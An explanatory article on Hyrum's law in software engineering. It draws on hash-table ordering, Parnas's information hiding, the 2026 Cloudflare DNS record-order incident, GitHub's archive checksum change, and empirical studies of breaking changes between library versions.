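# Hyrum's Law and the Unbounded Downstream Consequences of Program Behavior

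## What does Hyrum's law say?

Hyrum's law is the observation in software engineering that once a program has enough users, every behavior they can detect will have somebody relying on it, including behavior the program's makers never promised to keep. Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, made the observation while maintaining code that many other teams used. Programmers now cite it to explain why a small, seemingly harmless change to a popular program so often breaks something. It also applies to AI systems that write code, which can meet every written requirement of a task and still break software that nobody told them about.

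### An example: the order of a hash table

Programmers build most software on top of other software. Someone who needs to store a list of names and phone numbers calls an existing library instead of writing the storage code herself. An application programming interface, or API, is the set of calls through which one program uses another. The implementation is the code behind the interface that does the work. Wright compares them to the parts of a car, where the steering wheel and pedals are the interface and the wheels and engine are the implementation. The contract is what the provider promises to users, in documentation or in a published standard. Observable behavior is everything that a user can detect about the running system, including its answers, their order, the time they take, the wording of the error messages and the bugs.

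Contracts cover only part of observable behavior. One example is the order in which a hash table, one of the most common ways to store data, lists its items. For each item, the code computes a number called the hash and uses it to choose one of a row of slots called buckets. To find the item again, the code recomputes the hash and looks only in that bucket, which is fast. To list the whole table, the code goes through the buckets in turn, so the order of the items depends on the hash function and the number of buckets, and usually looks arbitrary. *Software Engineering at Google* (2020), edited by Titus Winters, Tom Manshrek and Wright, gives an example in the programming language Python, where a set containing apple, banana, carrot, durian and eggplant prints in the order durian, carrot, apple, eggplant, banana.

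A programmer can't count on getting that order next time. The maintainers of Java, another widely used language, write in the documentation for HashMap, its standard hash table, that the class "makes no guarantees as to the order of the map". But *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* (2021), an essay by an engineer who worked on moving a large company's code to newer versions of Java, reports that HashMap's order stays the same for years and changes only with some major releases. That is long enough for people to depend on it, mostly by accident. For example, a programmer might write a function that returns a HashMap, see the items come out as foo, bar, baz, and write a test that checks for that order. The test is wrong, but it keeps passing until a Java upgrade changes the order.

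The dependence can also be indirect. As the Google book notes, a library may copy the contents of a hash table into a reply that it sends to another program. That program's developer may come to rely on the order of the contents without knowing that they came from a hash table.

Maintainers do have reasons to change the order. In *JEP 180*, a proposal for Java 8, Duigou (2013) wanted to speed up HashMap when many items land in the same bucket. HashMap kept such items in a linked list, and finding one could mean checking them all. He proposed a balanced tree instead, in which the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, so searching a bucket of 1,000 items would take about 10 steps instead of up to 1,000. This would probably change the iteration order, and Duigou noted that the specification allowed that. But he left the older class Hashtable, which dates from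 Java 1.0, unchanged because some legacy code was known to rely on its order, even though Java's maintainers had promised an order for neither class.

In version 3.6 of CPython, the standard implementation of Python, dictionaries (the language's built-in tables of keys and values) kept their items in insertion order, but only as an implementation detail. In December 2017 Python's creator, Guido van Rossum (2017), closed a mailing-list discussion, *Guarantee ordered dict literals in v3.7?*, with the ruling "Dict keeps insertion order", and Python's release notes for version 3.7 list the order as an official part of the language. An addition to Python's manual, *Document dict insertion order guarantee as of 3.7*, shows that a key keeps its place when its value changes but goes to the end if a programmer deletes it and adds it back. The same program, unchanged, could therefore rely on an implementation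 detail under 3.6 and on a guarantee under 3.7.

### Wright's wording and where it came from

The Google book states the law this way: "With a sufficient number of users of an API ..."

The word "somebody" means that the law requires only one dependent for each behavior, where a dependent is any program, organization or person that relies on the system. Most users may rely on very little. Contracts still have some value, despite the phrase "it does not matter". The book's editors think that clear promises give the owner of an API some freedom, and that the difficulty of a change also depends on how useful people found the behavior. Whether "all" is literally true is an empirical question.

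Wright spent five years improving Google's core C++ libraries, which much of the company's other software depends on, before he moved to tools for changing code across the whole company. He kept finding that even the simplest change to a library caused a failure in some distant system. In a 2024 interview on the podcast Software Engineering Radio, he described how his team changed a comment while reorganizing Google's functions for handling files. Comments are notes for human readers and don't affect what a program does, but the edit shifted the line numbers of the code below it. An engineer elsewhere in the company had pasted an error message, including its line number, into a test, and the test began to fail.

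Winters, a colleague at Google, named the law and popularized it. Wright had tried to call it "The Law of Implicit Dependencies". He also told the podcast that the observation was not new, and mentioned a strip from the webcomic xkcd. In the strip, a user who has set up his text editor to treat a rise in temperature as a key press complains that an update has stopped his computer from overheating when he holds down the space bar.

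Wright also described a stronger version, the law taken to its logical extreme: "Given enough use, there is no such thing as a private implementation." Let D₁ be the set of behaviors that the first user relies on, D₂ the set for the second user, and so on up to Dₙ. A maintainer who wants to break nobody has to preserve the union D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ. Part of that union lies inside the contract, and the rest, which was never promised, is the implicit interface. New users can only add to the implicit interface, and Wright claims that it grows until it matches the implementation exactly. By then, as he put it, "the implementation has become the interface", and any change will upset someone.

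That last step is an extrapolation from what Wright had seen in one very large body of code. A union of sets can keep growing without ever filling the whole space, so a program may have some behavior that nobody ever finds a use for.

He also thought that the implicit interface forms gradually, usually without users noticing. His example was speed. Even if a provider promises nothing about how fast a system answers, users get used to the speed they see and build on it. Suppose a lookup takes two milliseconds, and a team designs a web page that makes 200 lookups one after another. The lookups take 0.4 seconds in total, and nobody on the team thinks of this as an assumption. Then the provider switches to a design that saves memory but needs 20 milliseconds per lookup. Every answer is still correct, but the page now takes at least four seconds to load.

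### Code that works and code that lasts

The law appears in the first chapter of the Google book, in a discussion of the difference between code that "happens to work" and code that "is maintainable". The chapter defines software engineering as "programming integrated over time", and much of its argument is about how long code has to last. By its estimate, reasonable lifespans range from a few minutes to several decades, a factor of about 100,000.

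Hash order shows why a program's lifespan matters. Relying on that order is safe in a script that will run only once, but not in a program that has to run for twenty years, because in that time somebody will find a good reason to change it. Better hash algorithms are developed. Attackers also learn to slow a server badly by sending it thousands of items chosen to fall into the same bucket, and an unpredictable hash is one protection. The same line of code can therefore be sensible or cause a fault later, depending on how long people use it, which its author often doesn't know.

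The chapter compares the law with entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, which never decreases in a closed system. Engineers know this and still try to build efficient engines. Similarly, the chapter advises maintainers to expect hidden dependence and plan for it, but not to hope to eradicate it. This is good advice, but the comparison slightly overstates the evidence for the law. A century and a half of physics supports the second law of thermodynamics, whereas the chapter offers one company's experience and some well-chosen examples. In one vivid example, some languages shuffle hash order so that nobody can depend on it, and there is code that uses the shuffled order as a random-number generator.

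### Older forms of the idea

*The Secret History of Information Hiding* (Parnas, 2002) describes how David Parnas, a software engineering researcher, encountered the problem in 1969 at the Dutch company Philips, while on leave from his university. Over lunch, Jan, who was writing a compiler, asked Johan, the database expert, what opening a file involved. Johan drew the layout of an internal data structure on a napkin. Parnas objected but could not explain why. Jan's team filed the napkin in a binder, made copies and wrote their code to match the layout. Months later the layout changed, but nobody updated the napkin. The two products failed when the teams put them together, and from then on every change to the layout required changing both.

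Parnas made the general point in a 1971 paper, which Adrian Colyer summarized on his blog in *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (2016). Parnas argued that the connections between modules, the parts of a program, are the assumptions they make about each other. A programmer can therefore safely change a module only in ways that leave those assumptions true. Parnas considered it a dangerous oversimplification to think of the connections as the calls and data that pass between modules, as people tended to do. He also argued that even good programmers use whatever information they have, such as the knowledge that a list is in a certain order. He therefore proposed keeping such information from them.

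Parnas split a class project into five modules and had students write four different versions of each, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible combinations. He tested 25 at random, and all of them eventually ran. The students did not know which versions their own would have to work with, so they could rely only on the shared description of each interface. But few commercial systems have four interchangeable versions of every part. Users normally encounter a single implementation, and they can learn how it behaves just by running it.

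A developer of Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large amounts of data, made much the same point in a comment under Colyer's summary. Hadoop's source code is public, but he thought it too complicated for outsiders to study in any depth. His trouble came from behavior the developers had implemented unintentionally. Several threads of a program could safely write to a Hadoop file at once, although the general Java specification did not require this. The database HBase had come to rely on this behavior, and it broke when Hadoop's developers added encrypted files that lacked the same protection. They decided that the old behavior had become part of the system, so they documented it and patched the new code to match.

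Joel Spolsky, a programmer and software entrepreneur, approached the matter from the user's side in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), an essay on his site Joel on Software. An abstraction is a simplified picture of something complicated, and his law reads: "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and email, lets programmers treat the network as reliable, but everything slows down when the network is overloaded, and nothing arrives when a cable is cut. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, is supposed to let people state what they want and leave the method to the database, but on some servers a query that asks for a=b and b=c runs far faster if the programmer adds the redundant condition a=c. Spolsky complained that programmers have to learn how the hidden parts work anyway. Wright is concerned with what happens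 after a programmer learns the trick and adds a=c to her code, because the speed of her program then depends on a quirk that the database's makers never promised to preserve.

Vendors had dealt with the consequences for years through bug compatibility, the deliberate copying of an older system's faults. When Compaq built its computer to run software written for the IBM PC, Microsoft Flight Simulator would not run on it because of what the game's designer described as a bug in an Intel chip. Compaq had to match the IBM machine, including the bug. Microsoft Excel treats 29 February 1900 as a real date, although 1900 was not a leap year, to stay compatible with the older spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3, which did the same. Both vendors knew which product they had to match. Hyrum's law also covers behavior that nobody would call a bug, and dependents that the maintainer has never heard of.

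## How can a change that keeps every promise break software far away?

In January 2026 the internet company Cloudflare changed the order of a list in the replies from 1.1.1.1, its public service for looking up internet addresses. Every reply still contained the right information, but some computers could no longer find websites by name, and some office network equipment kept restarting. Neuteboom (2026) gave Cloudflare's account in *What came first*.

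### The edit that moved the aliases

The Domain Name System, or DNS, is a directory that matches the names people use, such as www.example.com, to the numeric addresses computers use to find each other on the internet, such as 198.51.100.1. Its entries are called records. An A record gives the numeric address for a name, and a CNAME record makes one name an alias for another. For example, www.example.com may be an alias for cdn.example.com, a name at the company that hosts the site. In that case, only cdn.example.com has an A record.

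A DNS lookup usually involves two programs. A stub resolver on the user's machine sends the query and reads the reply. A recursive resolver, such as 1.1.1.1, queries other servers, follows any aliases, and sends back the aliases together with the address.

To save time, 1.1.1.1 keeps copies of the records it has fetched. Each record has a lifetime, after which the resolver must fetch it again. In Neuteboom's example, the alias lasts 3,600 seconds and the address only 300. If people keep asking for the name, the resolver fetches the address twelve times an hour but the alias only once, so it usually has to combine a cached alias with a newly fetched address.

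The old code did this by creating an empty list, copying the saved CNAME records into it and then adding the new A records. Cloudflare's engineers only wanted to use less memory, so they added the CNAME records to the end of the list that already held the A records. This avoided the extra list and took one statement instead of four, but in some replies the alias now came after the address it led to.

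### How the programs read the reply

On Linux, programs commonly look up names by calling getaddrinfo, a function in the standard C library glibc. The function reads the reply once, from top to bottom, and stores the name whose address it is looking up. At a CNAME record, it replaces the stored name with the name the alias points to. At an A record, it keeps the address only if the record's name matches the stored name. The table shows what happens when a program looks up www.example.com.

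| Reply | First record | Second record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old order | CNAME: the stored name becomes cdn.example.com | A record for cdn.example.com: the names match | 198.51.100.1 |
| New order | A record for cdn.example.com: the stored name is still www.example.com, so the function skips it | CNAME: the stored name becomes cdn.example.com | No records left, so no address |

With the new order, the function finds the right name only after passing the address, and it never goes back. A reply with two aliases in the wrong order causes the same problem, even when both come before the address. Cloudflare had made a behavioral breaking change, which leaves the form of an API intact but makes software that depends on it fail when it runs.

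Most DNS clients had no trouble. The Linux program systemd-resolved, for example, loads all the records into a set and searches the whole set each time it follows an alias, so the order of the records doesn't matter.

Three lines of Cisco network switches fared worse than glibc. A switch connects the computers in an office to each other, and these switches looked up time servers by name to set their clocks. When a reordered reply arrived, the switch's DNS process hit a fatal error and the whole switch rebooted. iTnews' *Cloudflare DNS reply change crashed Cisco SME switches* reported that this happened every 10 to 30 minutes. Administrators found they could stop the reboots by turning off either DNS lookups or clock synchronization.

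In a notice published the same day, Cisco (2026) said the switches rebooted because they could not handle a certain format of DNS reply. A customer had reported a similar problem in at least one of the product lines years earlier. In *CSCvk43809*, ohornig (2018) described switches that rebooted periodically with a fatal DNS error after a change of DNS server, and worked again with older firmware. Cisco listed the same bug number in 2026. The customer's report shows that the switches' DNS code could already crash on some servers' replies in 2018, though it does not establish that record order was the trigger then.

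Cloudflare's status page, *Global Issues with 1.1.1.1 public resolver* (2026), described the new order as a conflict with the expectations of certain clients. Lawrence (2026), in *Cloudflare CNAME ordering issue?*, doubted that "expectations" was the right word for a switch that crashes when it gets an answer. He has a point about blame, because a reply from outside should never be able to crash a switch. But the distinction matters little for Hyrum's law, because the switches depended on 1.1.1.1 never sending a certain kind of reply, and that absence was also an observable behavior.

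### Why nobody caught it in time

The engineers made the edit on December 2, 2025, and released it to a testing environment on December 10. The worldwide release began at 23:48 UTC on January 7, 2026, and had reached 90% of Cloudflare's servers by 17:40 the next day. Cloudflare declared an incident at 18:19, began to undo the release at 18:27 and finished at 19:55. The problem had gone unnoticed for five weeks before the worldwide release and for more than 18 hours during it.

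An automated test of the record order would have caught the edit on the first day. Cloudflare's engineers had deliberately put CNAME records first when they wrote the resolver, but they had no test for that order because they found the standard ambiguous. Programmers tend to write tests for what they have promised, so the behaviors a contract leaves open are the least likely to be tested.

The contract in this case was RFC 1034, a standard Paul Mockapetris wrote in 1987. He described a reply as the answer, "possibly preface by one or more CNAME RRs", where RR means resource record. The word "preface" suggests an order, but it is hard to tell whether he meant to require one, because the convention of marking requirements with words such as MUST and SHOULD dates from 1997. He also wrote that the order of records in a set is not significant. But a set here contains only records with the same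 name, type and class, so that sentence doesn't cover the order of a CNAME record and an A record.

Some engineers think that RFC 1034 does specify the order, which would mean that Cloudflare did break a promise. In the RFC's algorithm, the server copies the CNAME record into the reply, switches to the new name and starts again, so a server that follows the steps literally puts the alias first. Andrews, who works for ISC, which maintains the widely used DNS server BIND, argued in *draft-jabley-dnsop-ordered-answers* that a server is broken if it follows different steps and gets a different result.

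But Mockapetris introduced the algorithm by noting that a server's actual algorithm would depend on its operating system and data structures. He also wrote that a resolver usually restarts the query when it finds an alias, which glibc's function does not do. A critic could therefore cite the same document against either Cloudflare or glibc. Neuteboom concluded that the standards require no particular order, which seems the fairer reading.

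*DNS: Order of CNAME and A in Authoritative Reply* (Corderoy, 2015) reports that Robert Elz, who had briefly shared a room with one of BIND's early developers, thought nobody had considered the order of the records relevant at the time. BIND put the CNAME record first because that was the obvious way to build a reply, and client programmers came to depend on that order because it made their code simpler.

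Corderoy also compared several clients. The DNS code in glibc, in the smaller library dietlibc and in the 1980s operating system 4.3BSD all needed the alias first. The library uclibc stopped at the alias and sent a second query, while the code in the programming language Go went back to the start of the reply. If a reply contained one address, then the alias, then another address, Go would return both addresses and glibc only the second. Corderoy had noticed the problem because a server shuffled its records. One alias and one address can appear in only two orders, and the network tool ping failed to find the host half the time.

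### An old habit on its way into a standard

Cloudflare went back to the old order and does not intend to change it again. Neuteboom's reason was that the owners of some affected systems rarely or never update them. Cloudflare also asked the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, to make the order official. The proposal, *Ordering of RRSets in DNS Message Sections* (Abley and Neuteboom, 2026), would require servers to add each new group of records to the end of the answer, which would put an alias ahead of the address it leads to. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months.

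Joe Abley circulated an earlier version in 2015, but it failed. IETF groups often gauge opinion by humming, and Kerr (2015), in *Ambiguous standards suck*, was mildly surprised to hear a strong hum against clarifying the order. One participant, Ray Bellis, thought any clarification should forbid clients from depending on the order. Vixie (2015), in *draft-jabley-dnsop-ordered-answers*, replied that more than a billion stub resolvers already did. Bellis's rule would have made the contract cleaner, but it would not have fixed the stub resolvers already in use.

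The new draft has moved slowly. In slides for an IETF meeting in March 2026, Abley and Neuteboom reported criticism that their wording was too broad, and asked the DNS working group to adopt the draft. The minutes of the group's next meeting, in July, do not list it among the items discussed (Hoffman, 2026, *Minutes IETF126*). On August 6 the two submitted a second version because the first had expired. Their change note said they had "bumped version number while we wait patiently for wg time", meaning time on the group's agenda. The draft was still a proposal from two individuals, and this version expires on February 7, 2027.

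The disputed wording matters for future software because the current draft lets a client refuse a reply whose records are not in the usual order, so new programs could legitimately depend on that order. The critics would prefer to say that servers should send the usual order and clients must accept any order. *Clarification of Requirements for the Ordering of RRSets in CNAME Responses* (Abley and Neuteboom, 2026), an alternative draft, comes closer to this. It would require servers to use the old order and recommend that clients accept any order. Old devices would keep working, and new clients would have less reason to depend on the order.

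### Identical files with different checksums

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had a similar surprise three years earlier. Its users can download any version of a project as an archive, a single compressed file. GitHub creates these archives on request with the program Git and deletes them after a while. On January 30, 2023, GitHub installed a version of Git that compressed archives with built-in code instead of the separate program gzip.

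The files inside the archives stayed exactly the same, but the same content can usually be compressed in more than one way. For example, a compressor might store eight identical letters as one run of eight or as two runs of four, and both expand to the same text. GitHub's *Update on the future stability of source code archives and hashes* (2023) explained that small differences in compression settings changed the bytes of the archives and therefore their checksums. A checksum is a short number computed from all the bytes of a file, which people use to detect changes.

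Bazel, a tool that builds programs from their source code, was one of the affected systems. Its users list the libraries they need, with a download address and a checksum for each, and Bazel stops if a download doesn't match its checksum. *How GitHub's upgrade broke Bazel builds* (2023), an essay on the incident, defends this strictness. If Bazel unpacked the downloaded archive first and checked only the files inside, an attacker could exploit a flaw in the unpacking code before any check took place. So the people whose builds failed had been following a sensible security practice.

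GitHub reversed the change the same day. In *Git archive checksums may change* (2023), it said that it did not guarantee the checksums of automatically generated archives. But according to the Bazel essay, GitHub's staff had given conflicting answers. One engineer had commented that the checksums were not stable, while product managers and support engineers had at other times said that they were. GitHub later conceded that it had not always been clear. Hyrum's law assumes that everyone can tell what the contract promises, which GitHub's users could not do reliably when its employees disagreed.

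There had also been a warning in October 2022, when several people working with Arch Linux, a version of the Linux operating system, noticed that their own copies of Git no longer produced the same archives as GitHub. In *git 2.38.0*, carlson (2022) replied to a message about it on a public mailing list. GitHub knew the compression default had changed but did not expect so many people to be affected.

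On February 21, 2023, GitHub promised to keep the archives identical, byte for byte, for at least a year. It also promised six months' notice of any later change, unless it had to fix a critical security flaw. These promises limited what GitHub could change. For example, it wanted to fix the timestamps in its zip files, but decided to work around them instead.

GitHub had promised stable archives, but the developers of Git, the program that generates them, make no such promise. Three days after the incident, *git archive docs* (Bjarmason, 2023) proposed changes that would restore gzip as the default and state in the manual that the output could change. In an April 2026 message quoted in *Git generated tarballs and Debian* (Tso, 2026), carlson repeated that Git does not guarantee identical archives across versions. He recalled that an earlier change had broken kernel.org, which distributes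 the core of Linux, because of the same assumption that archives would stay identical.

### How dependence forms and spreads

Both incidents began with a behavior that stayed the same for a long time without anyone having to promise it. DNS servers had generally put aliases first since the 1980s, but many vary the order of the A records for a single name to spread visitors across several machines. Moerbeek (2026) told a user in *Cname/A Record order* that the resolver PowerDNS Recursor does both, sending the aliases first and shuffling the final records. Testing would probably expose a client that needed the addresses in a fixed order, but a client that needed the alias first would pass every time.

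Then a programmer relies on the stable behavior, usually without noticing, as some did with Java's hash order. Promised and unpromised behaviors look alike in a running program, so the programmer would have to read the contract to tell them apart, and even the contract may be unclear, as RFC 1034 was.

Other people then build on that programmer's work. Anyone whose program calls getaddrinfo also depends on the record order, even if she has never heard of a CNAME record. If 1,000 programs call such a function and each runs on 1,000 machines, one assumption in that function can fail in a million places. So the number of programmers who relied on a behavior directly is a poor guide to how much damage a change will do.

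The dependence stays hidden until the behavior changes. As long as every reply puts the aliases first and in the right order, a client that needs this order will find the same addresses as one that doesn't. Watching them run won't reveal the difference until someone varies the order, either by accident, as Cloudflare did, or deliberately in a test. The failure may also appear far from its cause. The owners of the Cisco switches had to work back from crash logs to a change at another company.

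Undoing the change can restore service within hours, but it hides the dependence again without fixing the dependent software. Once everything works, the owners of that software have little reason to fix it, so the same problem can recur. Abley and Neuteboom's slides list the same DNS bug in 2002, 2015 and 2026, and the Bazel essay mentions at least three occasions when changed archives broke builds.

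## How often are unpromised behaviors depended on, and does the number of users decide it?

Engineers write up changes that break something but seldom those that break nothing, so cases like Cloudflare's show that hidden dependence occurs but not how often. Hyrum's law also ties dependence to having enough users. Probability theory gives a rough idea of how many that might be, and researchers have measured parts of the answer.

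### The chance that somebody relies on a behavior

Suppose a system has n users, and each one relies on a certain unpromised behavior with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that none of them relies on it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the system has 50 such behaviors, also independent of each other, the probability that every one of them has at least one user relying on it is [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]⁵⁰. The table gives both probabilities for p = 1 in 100,000.

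| Users | A given behavior has a dependent | All 50 behaviors have a dependent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | practically zero |
| 100,000 | 63% | about 1 in 9 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 99.8% |

The change is abrupt. With 100,000 users, about 18 of the 50 behaviors still have no user depending on them, but with 690,000 there is a 95% chance that every behavior has at least one. This may be why the law sounds absurd to maintainers of small libraries but obvious to those who maintain popular ones.

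For any p above zero, the chance approaches 1 as n grows. This would make the law a theorem if real users fit the assumptions, but they don't. For one thing, they share libraries and copy each other's code. Suppose a million people all reach the system through 100 client libraries, and only the library developers choose what to rely on. The chance that anyone relies on the behavior then falls from 99.995% to 0.1%.

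The expected number of dependents is ten whether users are independent or share a library. Independent users nearly always include a handful of unrelated dependents, while a shared library usually produces none and very occasionally 10,000 at once. The Cloudflare incident was a bad case of the latter, since every program that called one glibc function relied on the assumption built into it. So n should be the number of separate decisions, which is much smaller than the number of users and which maintainers rarely know.

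The probability p also varies between behaviors. If p is 1 in 100,000, a million users almost certainly include at least one who depends on the behavior, but if p is 1 in a billion, the chance is only 0.1%. Some behaviors are useful to no one. If even one of the 50 has p = 0, the chance that all 50 have dependents is zero, no matter how many users there are.

Finally, the model requires a list of behaviors, and nobody can write a complete one. A sorting function returns a result for every possible list, but people will only ever sort a finite number of lists. If each result counts as a behavior, almost all behaviors will never be used. If "puts equal items in their original order" counts as one behavior, a single program can rely on it for every list. Wright's wording is compatible with either way of counting.

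### Observational equivalence

Programming language theorists use a concept called observational equivalence, which avoids the counting. Two implementations are observationally equivalent for a set of programs if every program in the set behaves the same with either one. For example, if a new version of Java's HashMap changes the iteration order, the old and new versions are equivalent for programs that only look up single items, but not for a program that prints the whole table. The more programs in the set, the harder it is for two implementations to be equivalent.

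A contract usually permits several implementations, and some programs behave differently depending on which one they use. In *NonDex*, a paper about a testing tool of that name, Gyori, Lambeth and colleagues follow the computer scientist Barbara Liskov in calling such a specification underdetermined. Its implementations can return different results for the same input, even if each one always returns the same result for that input.

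A program relies on a difference between two implementations only if it works with one and fails with the other. If it prints a list in a different order and nobody minds, it reveals the difference but doesn't rely on it. Let A be the current implementation, P the set of all programs that anyone could write for the API, and U the set of programs that people actually run. The strongest form of Hyrum's law is that once U is large enough, any replacement for A that would make some program in P fail will also make some program in U fail.

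Together, the programs in use come to depend on every behavior that any possible program could depend on. A maintainer who treats every replacement that meets the contract as safe assumes nearly the opposite, that programs in U rely only on what the contract promises.

### What "unbounded" can mean

The consequences of replacing A can be unbounded in the sense that nobody can list them all in advance, even though they are finite because U is finite. In *Lightweight Syntactic API Usage Analysis with UCov*, Monce, Couturou and colleagues (2024) show that a Java class with a single public method already allows five kinds of use: a programmer can refer to the class, create an object from it, extend it, call the method or override the method. The researchers think that library maintainers struggle to keep an accurate picture of even these uses, and that libraries therefore permit some that nobody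 intended. Including uses that depend on timing, order and error text would make the list much longer.

There may also be no known limit to how many programs a change can affect. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of changes that break other people's programs. One of its sources found that 61% of the Java programs it examined used code from libraries they had not declared as dependencies, because other libraries had brought those libraries in. A maintainer who looked up the declared users of such a library would miss these programs.

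There may be no date after which a maintainer can stop worrying about a change. The Java compiler copies certain constants from a library into the programs that use it. If the library's maintainer raises one of these constants, such as a maximum number of retries, from 3 to 5, a program compiled earlier keeps retrying three times, with no error, until someone recompiles it. On npm, the main repository of JavaScript packages, many projects accept a range of versions of each package they use, so a harmful change can reach them long after its release, when the installer picks a different combination of versions.

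All of this describes what maintainers can know. A company that keeps all its code in one place can search it for callers, so the effects of a change inside that company are much closer to bounded.

### Counting broken interfaces

Most researchers have studied whether maintainers keep the promise in a version number, which is easier to measure than hidden dependence. Under semantic versioning, a convention common in open-source software, a version number has three parts, such as 2.4.1. Maintainers raise the first (major) number to warn of incompatible changes. When they raise only the second (minor) or third (patch) number, they promise that existing programs will keep working. A tool can check much of this by comparing the names, parameters and types in two versions of a library.

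*Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021) replicated a study of Maven Central, the main public repository of Java libraries. The original study, by Raemaekers and colleagues, had found that breaking changes were widespread regardless of version number. The replication used a more accurate tool and excluded packages that nobody used as libraries. It found that 83.4% of 119,879 upgrades followed semantic versioning, but 20.1% of non-major releases contained a breaking change. The yearly share of such releases fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018.

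The researchers also looked at 293,817 clients, meaning programs that use a library, and found that the changes affected only 7.9% of them. Most clients didn't use the part that had changed, but those that did were very likely to break.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) did similar work on libraries in the programming language Go in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem*. They found that 28.6% of 59,527 non-major upgrades broke the rules of semantic versioning. Clients used only 3.1% of the things that changed, but those changes may have affected a third of the clients (50,485 of 151,589, counting each version of a program separately).

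A third is probably too high, because Li and colleagues counted a client as affected if its code referred to something that had changed, without compiling or running it. The most common case, 45.4% of the total, was a method added to an interface, which in Go is a list of methods that a type has to provide. That breaks programs that supply such a type, but normally not programs that only call the methods. Still, the gap between 3.1% and a third suggests that use is heavily concentrated on a few parts of each library, whereas in the simple model every behavior has the same p.

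*Understanding API Usage and Testing* (Zaki and Cadar, 2025) provides data for a rough test of whether the number of users matters. The researchers searched the code of 3,061 clients on GitHub for calls to the functions of 21 popular C libraries. In 16 of the libraries, at least one function had no caller. The table shows six of the 21 libraries, ordered by the number of clients listed in the database the researchers started from.

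| Library | Listed clients | Functions | Share that no client calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIDAPI | 100 | 24 | 0% |
| Vorbis | 165 | 78 | 0% |
| HDF5 | 215 | 983 | 61% |
| GLib | 365 | 4,417 | 34% |
| OpenSSL | 444 | 5,282 | 5% |
| LZ4 | 498 | 100 | 17% |

Across all 21 libraries, the rank correlation between the number of clients and the share of unused functions is about −0.2. Hyrum's law would suggest a negative correlation, but this one is too weak to distinguish from chance in such a small sample. A function's purpose seems to matter more. The unused functions were mostly near-duplicates of more popular ones, parts of obscure modules, or helpers for jobs such as debugging. In FFTW3, a library for Fourier transforms, most of them belonged to an interface called "guru", which is risky for careless users according to its manual.

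The test covers a narrow range, since no library in it has more than 498 listed clients, and a million clients might find a use for everything. It also concerns functions that the libraries offer openly, which is a general problem with counting interfaces. Unused functions do count against a literal reading of "all observable behaviors", at least among the programs researchers could see, because a function that nobody calls has no one depending on its quirks either. But a program that breaks because a public function has disappeared was entitled to rely on that function.

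One figure in the review by Chen and colleagues bears more directly on the law. Java developers can label part of a library "internal" to mark it as not meant for outside use, but about 4.8% of clients on Maven Central use such parts anyway. Updates break these clients 20.6% of the time, compared with 11.58% for updates in general.

### When the interface stays the same

Behavioral breaking changes are closer to what Wright had in mind, but a tool can't find them by comparing names and types. Chen and colleagues found 21 papers on what kinds of change break programs, of which 18 dealt with syntactic breaking changes and only nine with behavioral ones. Behavioral changes are not rarer, though. In one of the nine papers, Kong and colleagues classed 1,034 of 1,519 breaking changes in npm packages (68.1%) as behavioral. Removals came second with 13.9%.

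The behavioral group includes new default values and new ways of interpreting a user's settings, and a package's documentation may well have promised the old defaults and interpretations, so 68.1% can't be taken as the share of breakage that Hyrum's law explains. The figure also measures changes, not the programs that relied on what changed.

Some individual cases in the review do fit the law. Microsoft's Azure cloud service began including an extra field, ipTags, in some replies before the documentation mentioned it. The replies still contained everything they had before, but programs that could not handle an unknown field broke. Like the Cisco switches, these programs had relied on never receiving something.

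Mostafa and colleagues, whose work the review also covers, examined 296 behavioral incompatibilities in Java libraries. In 54.7% a method returned something different, in 35.5% it raised different errors, and in the rest it changed the program's internal state or had different side effects. About 36% were of a kind that only a carefully written test would detect, and this kind caused 54% of the 112 related bugs found in real programs. So a study that relies on simple tests will tend to miss the kind of change that causes the most bugs.

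Users often have to repair that damage themselves. *A study on behavioral backward incompatibility bugs in Java software libraries* (2017) examined 126 bug reports and found that client developers repaired 67% of the client bugs that were fixed.

In *Understanding the Impact of APIs Behavioral Breaking Changes on Client Applications*, Jayasuriya, Terragni and colleagues (2024) measured how often library updates change behavior that ordinary Java projects depend on. They took 8,086 clients that compiled and passed all their own tests, replaced outdated libraries with the latest stable versions, and ran the tests again. Of the 30,548 updates, 2.30% made a test fail even though the client still compiled. Two thirds of these breaking changes were in minor or patch releases, which are supposed to be safe.

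The researchers consider 2.30% an underestimate, because a client's tests rarely exercise everything it uses. Many projects had no tests, so the study could not include them. But some of the failures must have come from changes to documented behavior. The researchers also found that when a major update made a library reject a call it used to accept, about half of the error messages lacked the information a client developer would need to deal with the problem.

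A rate of 2.3% that sounds low to the owner of one client is high for a library's maintainer. If 100 clients each had an independent 2.3% chance of breaking, the chance that at least one broke would be 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The true figure is probably lower, because one bad release tends to break many clients together while other releases break none. But the calculation shows how users can be right that upgrades are mostly safe even if maintainers are also right that every change breaks somebody.

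### Shuffling the results on purpose

A more direct test would be to swap in a different implementation that the contract also permits and see which programs fail. New releases sometimes do this by accident. Programmers had come to rely on the order in which JUnit, a popular testing tool for Java, ran their tests. Gyori and colleagues recount that Java 7 changed that order, although its specification stayed the same, and that many projects' tests failed after the upgrade from Java 6.

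*Detecting Assumptions on Deterministic Implementations of Non-deterministic Specifications* (Shi, Gyori and colleagues, 2016) identifies 31 methods in Java's standard library whose documentation permits more than one result, such as those that list the contents of a set. The paper's tool, NonDex, makes each of these methods choose at random among the permitted results while a program's tests run. If a test passes normally but fails under NonDex, some code probably relies on a result that Java's maintainers never promised.

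They tried it on 195 open-source projects and found 60 such tests in 21 of them. They also tried it on 72 students' answers to the same programming assignment and found 110 such tests in 34 of the answers. Nearly half the students made an assumption of this sort, which is some evidence that people in similar situations make similar mistakes.

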